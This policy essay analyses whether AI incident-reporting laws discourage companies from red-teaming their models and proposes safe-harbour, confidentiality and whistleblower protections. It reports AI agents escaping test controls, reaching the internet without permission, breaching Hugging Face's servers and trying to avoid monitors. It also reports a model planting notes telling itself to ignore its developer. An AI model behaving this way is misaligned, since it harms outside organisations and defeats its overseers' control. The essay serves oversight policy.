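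A company can legally avoid discovering many jailbreaks by cancelling a test, narrowing it, or not following up an odd result. This is a different problem from hiding a jailbreak that the law requires the company to report.

### When testing pays

A simple model shows when a company would do this. Let p be the chance that a test finds a serious flaw, L the loss the company avoids by fixing the flaw, r the cost of reporting it, and c the cost of the test. The company pays c whatever happens. With probability p, it finds a flaw, which saves it L but costs it r. The test is therefore worth running if

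p(L − r) > c

Suppose a test costs $1 million (c) and has a 30% chance (p) of finding a flaw that would cost the company $10 million (L). With no reporting duty, the test is worth $3 million to the company. If the company must report the flaw, the test is worth running only while the cost of reporting (r) is below L − c/p, or about $6.7 million. If reporting costs $8 million, the test is worth only $600,000, so the company doesn't run it and any flaw it would have found stays in the model.

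Reporting a jailbreak would cost a company $6.7 million only if it led to something worse than paperwork, such as a lawsuit or a suspension. Anthropic's Fable 5 was suspended for more than two weeks after officials heard about one narrow jailbreak, so other developers have reason to worry about r even if they think a suspension is unlikely.

A reporting duty first discourages the tests least likely to find a flaw. If the chance of finding one is 15%, testing is financially worthwhile only while the reporting cost r is below about $3.3 million. At 10%, the company only breaks even if reporting costs nothing. These tests include searches for rare and unusual attacks, some of which could be very dangerous.

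When deciding how much to test, a company counts only its own losses (L). If a jailbreak helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on other people, so a company might test too little even with no reporting duty. Regulators can change this incentive in several ways.

| Situation | Testing pays if | Highest r at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty only | p(L − r) > c | $6.7 million |
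| Expected penalty (F) of $4 million for each serious flaw the company failed to find | p(L + F − r) > c | $10.7 million |
| Expected fine (D) of $500,000 for not testing | p(L − r) + D > c | $8.3 million |
| 50% chance (q) that an outsider will report the flaw anyway | p(L − (1 − q)r) > c | $13.3 million |

The expected penalty in the second row is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so a $20 million fine with a 20% chance of detection has an expected cost of $4 million. Such a penalty would be hard to apply fairly, because nearly every model has jailbreaks its developer hasn't found. It should cover only flaws that a competent test would have revealed.

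A fine for not testing is easier to enforce, but a company could comply by running an easy test, so the law would have to specify who tests the model, for how long and with what access. The last row assumes that a report does the company the same harm whoever makes it. If officials react worse to a report from someone outside the company, the company has even more reason to test.

The model also represents a test as a single decision, but companies learn in stages. A manager who didn't want New York's 72-hour reporting period to start could tell an engineer not to investigate a strange log entry. That instruction takes no effort to give and is harder for a regulator to spot than a cancelled test.

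### Why companies keep testing

But companies also have reasons to keep testing. Developers that have signed the EU's code must evaluate their most capable models before release, and the American state laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations, outside research, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. If OpenAI stopped testing for one of the risks the framework covers, California's attorney general could argue that the company had broken it.

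Audits make it harder for a company to cut back on red-teaming unnoticed. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois who saw that a company had run 50 jailbreak tests one year and five the next would presumably ask why. The auditor might not notice if the company still ran 50 tests but chose easier ones.

The risk of being sued for negligence both discourages and encourages red-teaming, because a victim can use the company's record of a jailbreak against it but can also argue that a careful company would have run the obvious test. Developers take this risk seriously. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI withdrew some of that support after a public backlash. Criminal liability is a weaker incentive when a model acts on its own, because, as Fischer and Presta explain,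 the main federal hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access.

Companies also risk having someone else disclose an incident first. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google disclosed it nearly two months later, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The most damaging example so far is Amazon's warning about Fable 5.

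Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared how share prices reacted to attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily and to attacks that companies kept quiet about but outsiders later uncovered. Prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a voluntary disclosure and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders exposed an attack. Part of the gap arose because companies tended to withhold the worst cases. The study therefore also supports the conclusions that companies hide attacks and that they have the most reason to hide the ones regulators most need to hear about.

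### Findings that nobody has to report

Current laws give companies little reason to avoid red-teaming. Most reporting triggers require harm, and the states exempt deception that appears in tests designed to elicit it, so a company would almost never have to report a jailbreak that it finds in its own testing.

There is good reason to exempt tests from reporting duties. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure the most it could do, so a dangerous answer doesn't mean that anything has failed. A company that had to report every such answer would either send regulators many useless notices or design less demanding tests.

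Under this protection, governments miss the earliest warnings, even when a red team finds a dangerous technique that also works on a competitor's model already on sale. It also rests on the assumption that tests stay inside the laboratory, but some in 2026 did not.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking ability. No user had jailbroken them. They were looking for material that might help them do well on the test. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work. Both lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

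OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives the dates in the table.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whom the companies told |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nobody outside OpenAI, in its account |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test but decided they didn't need to stop it | Nobody outside OpenAI, in its account |
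| July 5–6 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server, and took it offline | JFrog, which makes the server's software |
| July 7 | The hacking tests resumed | Nobody outside OpenAI, in its account |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody, because OpenAI hadn't noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent | The public and law enforcement |
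| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its part in the attack | The public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

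It is doubtful that any AI law required a report, even after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the EU's rules may not apply to the unreleased model. The EU's investigation may settle that question. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation also covers hacks by Anthropic's agents.

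California's law did not apply either, probably mainly because the break-in injured nobody and a model that gets past a network control isn't necessarily deceiving its developer. A regulator could argue that the evaluation exception didn't protect the test, because it measured hacking and wasn't designed to elicit deception. The New York and Illinois laws hadn't taken effect.

The case for an earlier reporting trigger is much stronger for the events of late May, when nobody had been hurt but agents were already getting around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. A brief notice to a government office then, six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, might have led someone to ask whether the tests should continue.

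A reporting duty might have changed nothing. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. A company can't report a danger it hasn't recognised, and the people who ran the response in June thought the test was safe to continue. A reporting duty would have helped most by requiring someone outside the testing team to review the signs.

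OpenAI tested aggressively and its monitoring worked at least some of the time, but it failed to act on the results. Its record therefore doesn't show that it avoided testing to escape a duty to report. Its later choices are more ambiguous. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that reviewed the incident, to examine only July 7 to 13, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June.

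Members of Congress have complained about both the disclosure and the monitoring. Representative Greg Casar (2026) told OpenAI that its answers were insufficient and that it had not released the logs he requested. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) warned that changes underway at OpenAI could make it harder to detect abuse and to repeat this kind of investigation. He attributed the changes to performance and profit, not to a wish to avoid reports. They could still reduce reporting, because a company that can't reconstruct what its agents did won't know whether it has something to report.

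### Tens of thousands of incidents

The breach was one of many such incidents. In *Scoop*, a September Axios story, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Axios's unnamed sources said the models had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments and tried to avoid monitors. The count includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

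Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, so the total depends partly on how much the companies test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it couldn't finish the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

A regulator could not read a full report on each of these events. If there were 30,000 and each took an hour to assess, the AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 people in August, would need about five months of full-time work. Developers could instead send regular totals, with details of only the most serious cases. Those totals should include the number of tests, since incidents might fall because the models had improved or because the company had stopped looking for them.

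OpenAI has adopted its own procedure for deciding which cases to publish. It announced this on September 16 in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six examples. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks:

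- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI will publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it will publish within 12 business days;
- cases that need a larger investigation, often because they involve other organisations, which will take longer.

An employee who thinks OpenAI should publish a case can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers disagree. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.

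One of the six examples is close to a jailbreak without a human attacker. An unreleased model put jailbreak-like instructions into summaries for its own later use, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries and disclosed them under the policy, although no statute clearly required it to.

The policy might also have given an early warning about the Hugging Face tests. If an employee had flagged the agents' unauthorised internet access on May 26 and reviewers had chosen the 12-day track, OpenAI would have published the case by June 11, a month before the break-in. But some agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month. Reviewers who knew this might have put the case on the slowest track, which is for the cases most likely to affect outsiders and has no fixed deadline.

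OpenAI can change or ignore the policy, which commits it to telling the public, not a regulator. The company seems to interpret its legal duty more narrowly than the policy. On September 18, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal EU report about its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed the incident and said the agents tried to exploit a security flaw, a claim OpenAI said it couldn't confirm.

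Euractiv wrote that OpenAI hadn't reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki, but the Commission has confirmed a filing on that case. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks without saying anything. The article also says the incident doesn't fit neatly into the EU code's categories.

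The UK's AI Security Institute was quicker when one of its own tests went wrong. On July 28 it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. By August 5, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), it had disclosed that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The report was embarrassing because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that block hacking. But it sells no models and has no share price to protect, so its r was much smaller than OpenAI's.

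### Evidence from older reporting systems

No study has yet measured whether reporting laws make AI companies test less. A 1974 aviation accident shows what can happen when a company doesn't tell others about a near miss. A United Airlines crew narrowly avoided hitting a hill while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the same hill, killing all 92 people on board.

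NASA's confidential reporting system began soon afterward. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system's two million reports show that people will use such an arrangement, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

Legal protection can greatly increase incident reporting. Under a 2001 law, Danish air traffic controllers had to report incidents but received confidentiality and protection from punishment if they did so promptly. Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) records a rise from 15 reports in the previous year to 980 in the first year under the new system. The comparison has no control group, and Nørbjerg worked for the air traffic service. But a sudden decline in air safety is unlikely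 to explain so large an increase, so controllers had probably left many incidents unreported previously.

The data-breach studies are more relevant in one respect, because they concern companies. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare states as they adopted notification laws at different times. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6.1%. Kesari later estimated that laws also requiring notice to the attorney general reduced identity theft too. Neither result shows whether companies searched less for breaches. If some did, the laws' benefits apparently outweighed the harm.

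The closest parallel to red-teaming is the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks can escape most of the penalty if it reports the violation within 21 days and fixes it, normally within 60. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

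That fits the simple model well, because immunity lowers r and recent enforcement raises the penalty a company expects for an undisclosed problem. A law that offered AI developers immunity but never inspected anyone would use only one of the two measures that worked.

### Protecting companies that report

An AI version of the audit policy could cover jailbreaks that a developer finds in its own tests, reports within a few days and fixes promptly. It should exclude those that have already hurt someone and those that the developer knew about and ignored. In the earlier example, the company would not run its test if reporting cost $8 million. If protection cut that cost to $3 million, the test would be worth $2.1 million, about twice what it costs to run.

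Confidentiality is the easiest protection to offer, and it keeps the details from attackers. But too much secrecy would also keep warnings from other developers, the same problem that United's private warning created in 1974. The agency receiving a report should be able to send the technical details to other developers without naming the company, and publish a general account after a fix. California already keeps its reports from the public, but its law doesn't require officials to pass technical warnings to other developers.

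A rule that filing a report is not an admission of fault protects companies less than it seems to, because a victim's lawyer can still use the facts in the report.

Limiting the use of reports in court would give companies more protection. A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure provides a model. It bars courts from admitting the required reports as evidence but doesn't shield records that a company created for other purposes. Under a similar AI law, someone injured through a jailbreak could still obtain the developer's test logs and emails, but the developer wouldn't have to fear that its own report would be used as evidence against it. Without the distinction between reports and other records, a company could keep its worst evidence from a victim by copying it into a report.

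Anthropic's case made it obvious that the government may react by suspending the model, and none of these protections addresses that danger. Limits like those the July version of the FRONTIER Act places on suspensions would help, especially if officials also had to explain the danger behind an urgent order.

Companies must also face penalties for reporting badly. The Next Web notes that the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for incomplete information as well as for breaches of the main rules. That discourages a company from filing a vague report to get credit for candour. But if regulators fined companies for honest gaps in a first notice, developers would delay reporting until they had finished investigating, so the penalty should apply only to facts they knew and left out.

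Whistleblower protection instead raises the chance that a hidden finding comes out. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

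California's SB 53 bans retaliation against the employees it covers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report AI safety concerns even if they aren't sure they saw misconduct, and treats retaliation as misconduct. It tells contractors to report to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. That could delay a warning from a contractor hired to attack a model.

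These protections are better suited to an engineer who has found a jailbreak than to one whose manager cancelled the test that might have found it. Without the test, the second engineer may not be able to show the specific danger that SB 53 requires. The law also protects her if she reports that the company broke its published safety framework, but cancelling the test breaks the framework only if the framework promised that test. To discourage deliberate ignorance, a legislature could protect anyone, including a contractor, who reports that a company cancelled or weakened a safety test to avoid having to report the result.
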